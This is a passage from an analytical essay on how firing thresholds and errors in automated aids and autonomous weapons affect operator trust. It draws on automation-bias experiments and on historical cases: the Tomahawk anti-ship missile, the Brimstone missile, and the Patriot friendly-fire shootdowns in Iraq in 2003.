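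Zuniga and colleagues attribute this largely to how little students lost by opening the window to check, whether or not they trusted the aid. Two seconds away from the drill would lose them about six minerals. The researchers also wrote a computer model of a person doing the task, which reproduced the students' behaviour well. The model learned from rewards alone whether to wait for a tone or check unprompted, and had no explicit memory of the aid's errors. The researchers suggest that telling people about the misses might make them check more.

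With 15 students in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect modest effects. It also differs in more than one way from the study by Dixon and colleagues, in which the aid missed 80% of failures and the students knew to expect this. Still, the comparison suggests that a threshold can rise a good deal before people react to the extra misses, at least if nobody tells them.

Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of Response Bias and Judgment Framing on Operator Use of an Automated Aid*, tested whether false alarms affect operators more broadly than misses only because they are easier to see. In a simulated baggage-screening task, text messages gave the aid's verdict and then feedback on each trial, so that misses were as easy to see as false alarms. False alarms still reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. People may react more strongly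 to false alarms even when they see both errors equally well.

### Aids that identify soldiers

Some researchers have used tasks closer to combat than watching a gauge. In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001) showed 91 students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma. The students had to say whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier, either with no aid or with one that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. At every level of reliability, they followed the aid when it was wrong more often than they rejected it when it was right. An imperfect record alone therefore doesn't lead people to abandon a target detector.

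Trust also depends on whether people know why an aid makes mistakes. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues found that students initially trusted such an aid, but came to distrust even a reliable one after watching it make mistakes. Students who had learned why the aid might err kept more of their trust in it and used the aid more. This gives some support to the idea that a crew will keep trusting a weapon that fails to fire at some tanks if they know it holds fire to avoid hitting buses.

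But the explanation also raised trust when the aid did not deserve it. A crew that accepts caution as the reason for every missed tank might keep using a weapon with a bad sensor. A strict threshold and a poor sensor can produce the same number of missed tanks, so the crew would also need to know how often the weapon attacks the wrong thing to tell them apart.

### Aids that answer "unknown"

Some combat identification systems send a signal to a person, whose transponder replies if he is a friendly soldier and the equipment works. If no reply comes, the system reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier with a broken transponder. This report resembles a referral to a human because it leaves the decision to the person holding the rifle.

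Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 people decide whether to shoot in a simulation of this task. They varied how often a target labelled "unknown" was an enemy, and told half the participants that rate. If most unknowns are enemies, a rational shooter should need less further evidence before firing. Participants who were told the rate adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience.

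In this study, people who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and people who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. But beliefs about the aid's reliability did not correlate directly with reliance, so someone who knows a system's success rate may still not act on that knowledge.

The correct reliability figure also changes from place to place. If a unit enters a village where most people without transponders are civilians, "unknown" becomes much weaker evidence of an enemy, even with the same equipment. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, therefore put the reliability on the aid's display, where it could change during the task. They compared pie charts with a random mesh pattern, and placed each either beside the identification or within it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when one display combined the identification and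 its reliability. The display depends on a good estimate of reliability, however, which soldiers entering an unfamiliar village may not have.

Later Canadian work also varied the aid's bias, its tendency to over-report or under-report targets. Justin Hollands, a researcher at Canada's defence research agency, told Motherboard for *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that participants who knew the bias were more likely to identify targets in accordance with it. They also detected targets much better with the aid than without it, "regardless of its bias". This suggests that a cautious aid can still be useful, and that telling people about its caution need not make them reject it. But following the bias is also risky. Soldiers who know that an aid tends to report too few targets should look harder when it reports nothing, whereas these participants moved towards its answers.

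Most of these participants sat at a screen, but *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* had 12 US military police soldiers fire live rounds from a rifle fitted with an identification system. They wore goggles that reduced their vision by different amounts, and the system was right either 100% or 60% of the time. Its reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot at, but not how many threats they missed. With only 12 soldiers, this is weak evidence that reliability had no effect on missed threats, but it fits with people using their own eyes to make up for a poor aid, as the students did with the gauge.

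### Abandoning a machine after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people's choice not to use a machine at all, which goes further than double-checking it. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts of, for example, how well business students would do on their course. Before the paid forecasts, they had to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, which in most of the experiments were their own.

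People who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. If soldiers react the same way, they might give up on a weapon that misses fewer tanks than a human gunner does, because they judge its misses more harshly.

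The forecasts erred by being too high or too low, so these errors do not correspond to misses and false alarms. The participants also saw the errors clearly, which weapon operators often would not. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A military counterpart might be a crew that can change the firing threshold within limits, though a bad adjustment could do more harm there than in forecasting, where it loses only some money.

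Other operators trust automation too much. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) reviews experiments in which people with an automated aid did better than people without one when the aid worked, but worse when it made an error, even though they were free to ignore it. Pilots trusted engine-fire detection systems too much even after learning that the systems could fail. Overtrust is more likely when a system has been reliable for a long time and when operators have other work to do. Its effects include errors of omission, in which operators miss a threat because the machine gave no alert.

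That is a reason to doubt that misses always erode trust. A busy operator who expects a weapon to find every target may take its silence as proof that an area is empty, and never discover the miss that would have lowered their trust.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment that looked for both reactions in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft and received advice from a human or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the adviser's description stressed its competence or testing.

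So the same record of missed targets could lead one crew to abandon a weapon and another to keep trusting it, depending partly on what they already know about AI. But the participants were members of the public taking advice on one aircraft at a time, so the experiment offers little evidence about how trust changes over weeks of seeing a weapon hold fire.

### Which errors operators see

Raising the threshold for attacking leads to fewer wrong attacks but more missed targets. People tend to notice a wrong attack because it leaves wreckage, but they tend not to notice a missed tank, which may leave no trace unless it opens fire. Whether a higher threshold makes the weapon look better or worse depends on how many of the missed targets people discover.

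Suppose the operators of the hypothetical recogniser from the first section notice every wrong attack but only some of the missed tanks. The table gives the number of errors they would notice in the tank battle and on the busy road where tanks are rare.

| Share of missed tanks noticed | Tank battle, lower threshold | Tank battle, higher threshold | Road, lower threshold | Road, higher threshold |
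|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5 | 99 | 10 |
| 10% | 55 | 45 | 99 | 11 |
| 50% | 75 | 205 | 100 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 405 | 100 | 18 |

In the tank battle, the higher threshold makes the weapon look better if operators notice fewer than about 13% of the missed tanks, and worse if they notice more. If a false alarm they notice reduces trust twice as much as a miss they notice, as it might given the results of Dixon and colleagues, that figure rises to about 26%. On the road, the higher threshold always makes the weapon look better, because there are so few tanks to miss and so many trucks to attack by mistake.

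Caution should therefore erode trust fastest where real targets are common and misses are easy to discover. Defence against missiles is the clearest case, because a missile the system ignores may hit what the system was protecting within seconds. A crew watching a weapon's camera feed will also see the weapon let a tank pass. People who launch a loitering weapon with no radio link may not learn of its misses or wrong attacks if these happen far behind enemy lines, so neither error would affect their trust until someone else reported it.

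Weapons that return unused or run out of fuel are a less obvious sign of caution. In the single-target example from Kish and colleagues, most munitions attacked nothing under a 5% cap on wrong attacks. A crew that didn't know whether a target was there could assume the area was empty. But if intelligence had placed a missile launcher there, the crew would count each unused munition as a miss, even though nobody had seen the launcher, so good intelligence would make them lose trust in a cautious weapon sooner.

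A single dramatic miss may also matter more than the table implies. Each missed tank that the crew learns about is counted as one error, but a tank that kills members of their unit would hardly affect them in the same way as one that a patrol finds abandoned the next day. The experiments can't be used to estimate the difference, because no participant was in danger from anything an aid missed.

### From simulators to weapons

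These studies differ from combat most obviously in their participants. *Leading the Convoy* put a military and a civilian sample through the same simulation and found that the two groups perceived the situation differently and made different decisions. Students may accept an aid's false alarms because nothing serious follows, while soldiers trained to identify targets before firing would not. Soldiers may also keep using equipment because an order or a drill requires it. The live-fire study is valuable because its participants were serving soldiers, but there were only 12, and their targets could not return fire.

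Most of these experiments also let the operator correct the aid's mistakes. Students with the miss-prone aid caught nearly all its misses because the gauge was in front of them. The crew of a loitering weapon cannot directly see ground 70 miles away. If they stopped taking the weapon's silence to mean that an area was clear, they would have to search it again with a drone or a patrol, or treat it as still dangerous. Checking would take far more effort than it did in the simulated mine, so distrust might lead them to switch to a different weapon sooner.

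False alarms in these experiments differ even more from those of an autonomous weapon. When an aid signals a failure that isn't there, the operator loses a second or two and some confidence, whereas a weapon that fires by itself at a false target may kill civilians or friendly troops before the operator can react. Wrong attacks could therefore damage trust even more than the experiments suggest. But soldiers under attack may care much more about an enemy the weapon ignored than about a truck it wrongly destroyed somewhere else. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that some of the earlier findings against false alarms may have depended on how serious participants thought each error was.

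The gauge failed in half the trials, but real targets can be rare. When they are, a cautious weapon will be silent most of the time, and usually correctly, so operators may take a long time to learn that it misses many of the targets that do appear. The main part of the experiment by Dixon and colleagues lasted about 40 minutes, but a unit might use a weapon for months, hear about its failures from other units, and receive a software update that makes its past record a poor guide.

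Over that time, crews might learn to send a cautious weapon only against targets in the open, just as students with the miss-prone aid adapted to its errors and made good use of the few alerts it gave. But if crews stop launching a weapon because of its bad reputation, they won't see its successes and may not learn that it has improved.

None of these experiments tests whether a high firing threshold leads operators to leave a weapon switched off. Zuniga and colleagues varied the threshold and found that reliance did not fall. Dixon and colleagues found that it did fall with an aid that missed far more, but their students could not switch the aid off. Dietvorst and colleagues let people reject a machine, but the machine made forecasts and had no threshold. A full test would give serving personnel a weapon in a realistic exercise, with the same sensor set to several thresholds. They would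 learn of missed targets only as they would in the field. They would also need another way to do the job and the freedom to leave the weapon unused.

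## Two missiles whose autonomous mode commanders would not use

Unlike the students watching the gauge, a commander who distrusts a weapon can choose not to fire it. In the 1980s the US Navy had a missile that could find a ship by itself, and from 2005 the Royal Air Force (RAF) had one that could find a tank. For years commanders were unwilling to let either missile find its own target, mainly because it might hit something else.

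### A missile that searched for ships beyond the horizon

The Tomahawk is an American cruise missile, in effect a small pilotless jet with a warhead. Its anti-ship version, TASM, entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Weapon Choice*. It could attack a ship about 250 nautical miles away, while the Navy's other anti-ship missile, the Harpoon, had a range of about 60. No ship's own sensors could detect a target at TASM's full range, so a helicopter, patrol aircraft or other outside source had to find it first.

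The crew launched the missile in the general direction of the target and had no way to correct it afterward. Some distance before the target's expected position, the missile began to weave from side to side, according to the reference article *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. A passive receiver searched for enemy radar transmissions, and the missile's own radar locked on to a ship. The missile then flew at the ship just above the waves.

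Work explains that because the target kept moving, the search had to cover everywhere it could have reached at full speed since the launch, though in practice it had been moving since the earlier sighting. *Tomahawk Part 2*, an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, puts the time for a sighting to reach the firing ship at several hours in the early 1970s, and usually less than an hour in the finished system. The missile then needed about half an hour to fly 250 nautical miles. The table shows how the search area grows for a target with a top speed of 30 knots, and assumes one merchant ship per 1,000 square nautical miles.

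| Age of the sighting at launch | Distance the target could have moved (nautical miles) | Area to search (square nautical miles) | Merchant ships in that area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 800 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 46 | 6,600 | 7 |
| 3 hours | 106 | 35,000 | 35 |

The area grows with the square of the time, so a one-hour delay makes it about eight times as large. The merchant ships are false targets like those in Kish and colleagues' model, and TASM, like the munitions in that model, could attack only once.

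The passive receiver was meant to help with this. If it responded only to the target's type of radar, the missile could pass over merchant ships. But it would also pass over a warship with its radars off, although Naval Gazing notes that ships tend to switch them on when they detect an incoming missile. Against a silent ship, relying on the receiver had the same effect as raising the firing threshold.

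Naval Gazing also describes a simulation from the 1980s with 139 missiles. Seventeen hit their intended target, 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ships, and the other 61 presumably hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90% to hit the intended target. The article gives no source for these figures, so they are hard to check.

How bad such a record is depends on the war. If every enemy ship is a valid target, 70 missiles made correct attacks and eight made wrong ones. Firing then does more good than harm if hitting a neutral ship is less than about nine times as bad as letting an enemy ship go. But if a government has authorised an attack on only one particular ship during a crisis, the hits on other warships are also wrong attacks and might start a wider war. By that standard, 61 attacks were wrong and 17 were correct.

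Officers at the time seem to have drawn a similar distinction. For *Army of None*, military technology researcher Paul Scharre interviewed Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on TASM in the 1980s. McGrath called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". The missile could not accurately tell enemy ships from merchant ships in its path. The risk of hitting a merchant ship might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but in anything less, a captain was unlikely to get approval to fire.

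McGrath also had a reason unrelated to merchant ships, which was that the missile would be lost if the target was no longer in the search area. A captain had few missiles, they were expensive, and there might be another battle the next day. A higher firing threshold would have made this problem worse, because more flights would have ended without an attack. So the Navy could not have won over an officer like McGrath just by raising the threshold.

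This is one officer's recollection, decades later, but officials had doubts before the missile entered service. The GAO, which audits for the US Congress, reviewed the programme in 1981. *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* cites the Navy's own evaluation of tests and exercises in 1978, which found that its ability to detect, identify and target ships over the horizon was seriously limited. Identification was among the weakest parts. The report also criticises the testing for lacking specific criteria for success and taking place in a structured environment.

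Engineers who worked on the missile were more positive. In *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory*, Hatch, Luber and Walker describe exercises called Outlaw Shark, in which a ship and a submarine in the Mediterranean simulated TASM launches using position reports from many sources. They write that the exercises proved such targeting feasible. The Navy then built the method into its launch systems, which chose a search pattern and calculated a probability of success for each attack. Hatch, Luber and Walker were not neutral judges, because their laboratory took part in the exercises. Simulated launches also cannot show whether a captain would act on the calculated probability in a real crisis.

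### Why the Navy withdrew it

*Army of None* says that TASM was retired in 1994. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the missile was short-lived because ships several hundred miles away were hard to identify and target, and because a fast ship could travel far while the missile was in the air. But the Navy knew about these problems before 1982 and still kept the missile for twelve years.

The enemy had changed by then. Hatch and colleagues quote the Navy's leaders describing the service in April 1991 as "untethered" from its earlier concern with a global war at sea. According to Naval Gazing, the Navy quickly discarded TASM once the Cold War ended and converted the missiles to attack targets on land. The land-attack version had just proved effective in the 1991 war against Iraq, when American ships and submarines launched 297 of them.

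The case for TASM had never been strong in other respects either. In 1981 GAO described the threat TASM was meant to counter as relatively low, and noted that nobody had officially approved the need for its mission. The programme cost about $4.4 million per missile, compared with $886,000 for the Harpoon.

Distrust and the end of the Soviet threat probably worked together. By McGrath's account, all-out war with the Soviet fleet was the one situation in which commanders might have accepted the risk to merchant ships. Once that war became unlikely, they no longer had any situation in which they would want to fire TASM. Work notes that the Navy never used it in combat, but that alone is weak evidence of distrust, because the war it was built for never happened.

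### Brimstone and the limits on its search

Brimstone is a British missile for destroying armoured vehicles. It weighs about 50 kg, so one aircraft can carry twelve or more. Its radar uses millimetre waves, which are short enough to pick up details of a vehicle's shape. The missile compares the radar returns with stored signatures of target types and ignores objects that do not match. Crews can fire it at vehicles they cannot see. According to the American think tank CSIS, it then searches a preset area, or "kill box", and attacks a vehicle it recognises there. If it finds none, it destroys itself.

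These limits matter because nobody can correct the missile after launch. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do and the ability to step in when it goes wrong. A crew firing Brimstone in this mode has only the ability to predict. A kill box makes prediction easier, because the crew needs to know only what is inside the box. If every vehicle there is an enemy tank, the missile cannot attack a bus by mistake, even if it recognises targets poorly. As in Kish and colleagues' model, a smaller search area reduces wrong attacks without a stricter threshold.

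A Brimstone missile that finds no target by the end of its search self-destructs. Otherwise, it might fly on over ground that no one had checked, or come down with a live warhead. Brimstone's designers rejected that model's "go for broke" tactic and accepted the loss of the missile.

Both safeguards depend on good information before launch. A column of tanks may stay in a small area long enough for a missile to reach it, but TASM's search area had to keep growing while its target was out of sight. A vehicle can also drive into a kill box after the crew has fired.

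### Why Brimstone stayed out of Afghanistan

Brimstone entered service in March 2005, according to Army Technology, when Britain was fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. FlightGlobal explained that the missile was designed for use against massed formations of enemy armour, which were far removed from those wars. In a later article, FlightGlobal called the radar-only seeker incompatible with the rules of engagement, a military authority's orders on when and against whom its forces may use weapons. These orders therefore ruled out the missile whether or not pilots trusted it.

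Raising the firing threshold would not have helped, because a radar cannot distinguish an insurgent's pickup truck from a farmer's when the only difference is who is driving. Limiting the missile to tanks would have made it safer but left it almost nothing to attack. The radar mode was therefore absent partly because it had little to offer in Afghanistan, even to a commander who trusted it completely. Its absence was probably not disuse, in the sense of neglecting automation that would have been useful.

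In May 2008 the RAF issued an urgent requirement for a seeker that combined radar with laser guidance, and the new version reached Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009. A person marks the target with a laser beam, and the missile homes in on the reflected light. MBDA, the European company that makes the missile, advertises an operator in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement" (*Brimstone*, 2017).

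The laser also made the missile more capable. MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) describes a laser-only mode for stationary targets that reflect little or no radar, which the old missile could not have found. Another mode combines laser and radar against fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings. The missile also kept its original fire-and-forget mode. With a person choosing the target, the RAF used so many of the missiles over Afghanistan and Libya that it needed more in 2011.

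### The radar mode in Libya and Ukraine

The radar-only missile was finally used in combat in Libya on 15 September 2011. NATO had located a large group of armoured vehicles near Sebha, where government troops were reportedly shelling civilians. Two Tornado jets fired 24 missiles at them. The first jet fired six, the second fired twelve, and the first then fired six more, according to Times Aerospace's *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success*. The RAF still had large stocks of the missile from the original production contract.

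The British defence ministry's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* says that before the strike at Sebha, crews in Libya and Afghanistan had fired Brimstone one at a time, using the laser. At Sebha the radar guided each missile to a separate target. An early, incomplete damage assessment mentioned seven or eight targets, which is too little information to work out how often the missiles hit or whether any hit the wrong thing.

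The RAF became willing to use the radar mode without needing a better recogniser, because reconnaissance had found many real targets close together, which raised the base rate, and the crews knew where to send the missiles. A commander could therefore reasonably refuse the radar mode over an Afghan road and approve it at Sebha without changing their opinion of the missile.

Britain has also supplied Brimstones to Ukraine since 2022, and Ukrainian crews have fired them from trucks. A crew on the ground usually cannot see a tank several miles away, so it must either use the radar mode or have a drone or someone closer mark the tank with a laser. Russian armour near the front, where many civilians have left, is much closer to what Brimstone's designers expected than anything in Afghanistan. But a damaged civilian car or a Ukrainian armoured vehicle may still be nearby, and many Ukrainian vehicles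 are the same Soviet-designed types that Russia uses.

### What it cost to bring a person back in

Both cases suggest that a weapon needs some protection against wrong attacks to be useful at all. For Brimstone, a change that made wrong attacks less likely led to more attacks on real targets, because commanders began to use it. Neither case shows how operators respond to a weapon that holds fire too often, because commanders distrusted these missiles for other reasons. McGrath's worry about wasting missiles is the closest either case comes to such evidence.

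The redesigns also added information, which raising a threshold does not do. The information came from a person who could see the target or from a sensor that still had it in view, and someone had to be in a position to supply it.

The main drawbacks of guiding Brimstone by laser were slower attacks on multiple targets and greater exposure to enemy fire. Someone has to keep the laser on the target until the missile arrives, and cloud or smoke can block the line of sight. An aircraft with one laser can mark only one target at a time, so it could not repeat the Sebha salvo in the same few moments. A crew that has to watch its target also cannot fire from behind cover and leave. This mattered little over Afghanistan, because the insurgents had few weapons that could threaten a high-flying jet. Against an army with modern air defences, the aircraft or the soldier holding the laser might not survive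 long enough to guide several missiles.

Retiring TASM first reduced the range at which the Navy could attack ships with missiles like the Tomahawk, because it then relied on the Harpoon, whose range *Army of None* gives as 67 nautical miles. In 1994 work began on a Tomahawk that could attack both ships and land targets, possibly with a radio link or the ability to find targets for itself, but the Navy cancelled it two years later because it was too expensive. McGrath told Scharre that he would most want a datalink in a new missile, not autonomy, because officers would have far more confidence in a missile they could update in flight.

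The Tomahawk that entered service in 2004 had a satellite link, although its targets were on land. In a January 2015 test against a moving ship, a surveillance aircraft sent the ship's position to a command centre in California, which passed updates to a Tomahawk in flight. The missile hit the ship, as C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015) reports. Such guidance could also recover some range. TASM's search pattern had cut its useful reach from 450 to 250 nautical miles, by Naval Gazing's figures, and a missile that receives the ship's position has less need to search.

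But the surveillance aircraft has to stay close enough to see the target. Defense Industry Daily notes that a linked Tomahawk threatens ships only if the platform tracking them can survive their defences. The Soviet Navy accepted this risk during the Cold War, when it used aircraft to find American ships and update its missiles. American submarines avoided such methods because they depended on staying hidden. An enemy can also jam the link.

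The Navy has since gone back to having the missile find ships itself, this time in addition to using the link. In its report for 2024, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, listed a Tomahawk with a new ship seeker as still in development. Sauer and Fabey (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, report that a destroyer fired what may have been this version during American strikes on Iran. Such a missile needs to search only the area its target could have reached since the last update. If the update is ten minutes old and the ship can do 30 knots, that is about 80 square nautical miles, a tenth of what TASM had to search even with a perfectly fresh sighting. If jamming cuts the link an hour before the missile arrives, the area grows to about 2,800 square nautical miles, and the missile again has to distinguish a warship from the merchant ships around it.

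## Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003

A captain who distrusted TASM could leave it in its launcher and lose little. Switching off Patriot, the US Army's missile and air defence system, is riskier because an enemy missile may be only minutes away from the people Patriot protects. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Commanders tightened control over the batteries after each shootdown, and after the second they required Air Force permission before any battery could fire.

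### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at screens. The radar tracks objects in the sky, and software classifies them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic challenge. Friendly aircraft, like the friendly soldiers in the combat identification experiments, carry a transponder that should reply. This system is called "identification friend or foe" (IFF).

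Patriot relies heavily on identification friend or foe (IFF) to avoid firing on friendly aircraft. In a 1988 exercise, Patriot batteries "fired" on half of the friendly aircraft that strayed into their zones under simulated jamming of IFF and radio. The rate fell to 6% when IFF was working again (UPI, 2003).

In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on air defence for the US Army to describe Patriot's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon with a human supervisor. In both modes, the crew can abort an interceptor in flight.

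Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a target. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

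That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. In Hawley's view, the Army came home complacent and began to trust automatic mode more than it deserved. The Patriot's reputation also rested on the Pentagon's initial claim, reported by UPI, that the system had shot down 41 of the 42 Scuds it targeted. GAO later put the rate at about 9%.

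Commanders also set a firing threshold through their orders. Under "weapons tight", a crew may fire only at something it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly, so a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder is at risk. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a superior's specific order. UPI cites reports that the Patriots were on weapons hold in 1991, when they fired on no allied aircraft. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery in 2003, found them on weapons free (*Blue On Blue*, 2004).

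### Three incidents in ten days

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its flight path matched the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, and the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply, and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

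The British board of inquiry found many contributing causes. The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, covering models from all over the world and not just the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was flying nearby. The US military's investigation concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

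Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile that disabled the Patriot. UPI, citing the Washington Post, reported that the crew had taken cover from artillery fire and left the system in automatic mode. If so, nobody was at the controls to notice that the target was friendly.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre. Riggs's sources say that the screens showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on one of the batteries, and that the symbol looked more credible than the false tracks the crews had seen before. An officer at the command centre ordered that battery to bring its launchers to ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so readying the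 launchers caused it to fire. It launched two interceptors before anyone could check whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, and White died.

Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that a military investigation concluded that both batteries and the command centre had mistaken White's jet for a missile. Hawley says that interference had produced a false missile track where there was no object. On his account, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to search for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead. Better recognition of aircraft might have prevented a misidentification but not a false track. The question may never be settled because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

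### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each engagement. About 60 Patriot units were watching the sky, so they had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat.

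Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, a low rate of one in 20,500, but those shootdowns were 18% of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts. The table shows how that share would change with the error rate if Patriots still engaged the same nine missiles.

| Friendly sorties that end in a wrong attack | Wrong attacks in 41,000 sorties | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
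| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the actual rate) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 0.09 | 1% |

Overall accuracy hides this. A Patriot force that never fired would have made the right decision about 99.98% of these flights and missiles, and the real one did so about 99.995% of the time. (Sorties are a crude unit here, since some aircraft never came near a Patriot and others passed several.)

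By the same arithmetic, a missing IFF reply was weak evidence of a hostile missile. If transponders had failed on only one sortie in a hundred, 410 friendly aircraft would have been silent, along with nine missiles. Patriot's software treated silence as a sign of a hostile missile. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted form of IFF "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and could not explain why nobody had fixed the problem.

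Iraq apparently fired no anti-radiation missiles. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the Iraqi weapons US Central Command identified were ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile. Much tighter criteria for classifying targets as anti-radiation missiles could therefore have saved the Tornado without letting any Iraqi missile through, though nobody knew that in advance. No Iraqi aircraft took off during the war either, and Phil Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked UPI why Patriots were targeting aircraft at all.

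Waiting can also reduce wrong attacks with little downside, if there is time. UPI describes a simulation, presented in 1995, in which friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds and hostile ones for at least 90. Crews who waited 60 seconds before firing cut the risk to friendly aircraft by 86% without letting more hostile aircraft through. The wait gave them new information about the target, as a better sensor would. The British board thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado too, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew had only about a minute and thought a missile was coming at them.

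Patriot missed some real threats. Victoria Samson, a defence analyst, wrote in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) that low-flying Iraqi cruise missiles were too difficult for it. She blamed their altitude, so a lower firing threshold would probably not have helped. Patriots also held fire on six ballistic missiles because of where they were going to land. UPI reports that those areas were unpopulated, so holding fire did no harm and saved interceptors.

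Patriot engaged nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so leaving it on did more good than harm if a wrong attack was less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. Army commanders credited the first interception with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters, and they feared chemical warheads. By most weightings of these two harms, a force that never fired would have been too cautious. That doesn't excuse the two shootdowns, since neither was needed to stop any of the nine missiles.

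### What commanders changed, and what they gave up

After a Patriot missile shot down the Tornado, Group Captain Simon Dobb, a British commander, praised the Americans for revising Patriot's rules of engagement. UPI reported that he assured his crews "that there is no danger of inadvertent engagement". Another Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, ten days after the Tornado's crew died.

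Hawley explains that one change was to keep batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before firing. This should have worked like a referral to a human, with a delay of a few seconds.

The launchers had only one switch for two decisions, preparing to fire and firing. According to Hawley, the officer at the command centre wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The order to get ready removed the only safeguard. An Army board later recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed the board's view to hindsight.

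The second tightening went much further. After White's death, the Air Force, which already had operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for every shot. Hawley notes that this decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be obtained.

The Patriots fired no more interceptors in the war, and Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The restriction therefore did no harm, but only by luck. All nine engagements had come in the two weeks before it, and on 3 April nobody could be sure that Iraq had run out of missiles. If another had come towards a crowded base, it might have arrived while the defenders were still waiting for an answer. The lack of further wrong attacks is also not strong evidence that the restriction worked. There had been two in about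 two weeks before it, so two weeks with none could easily have happened by chance.

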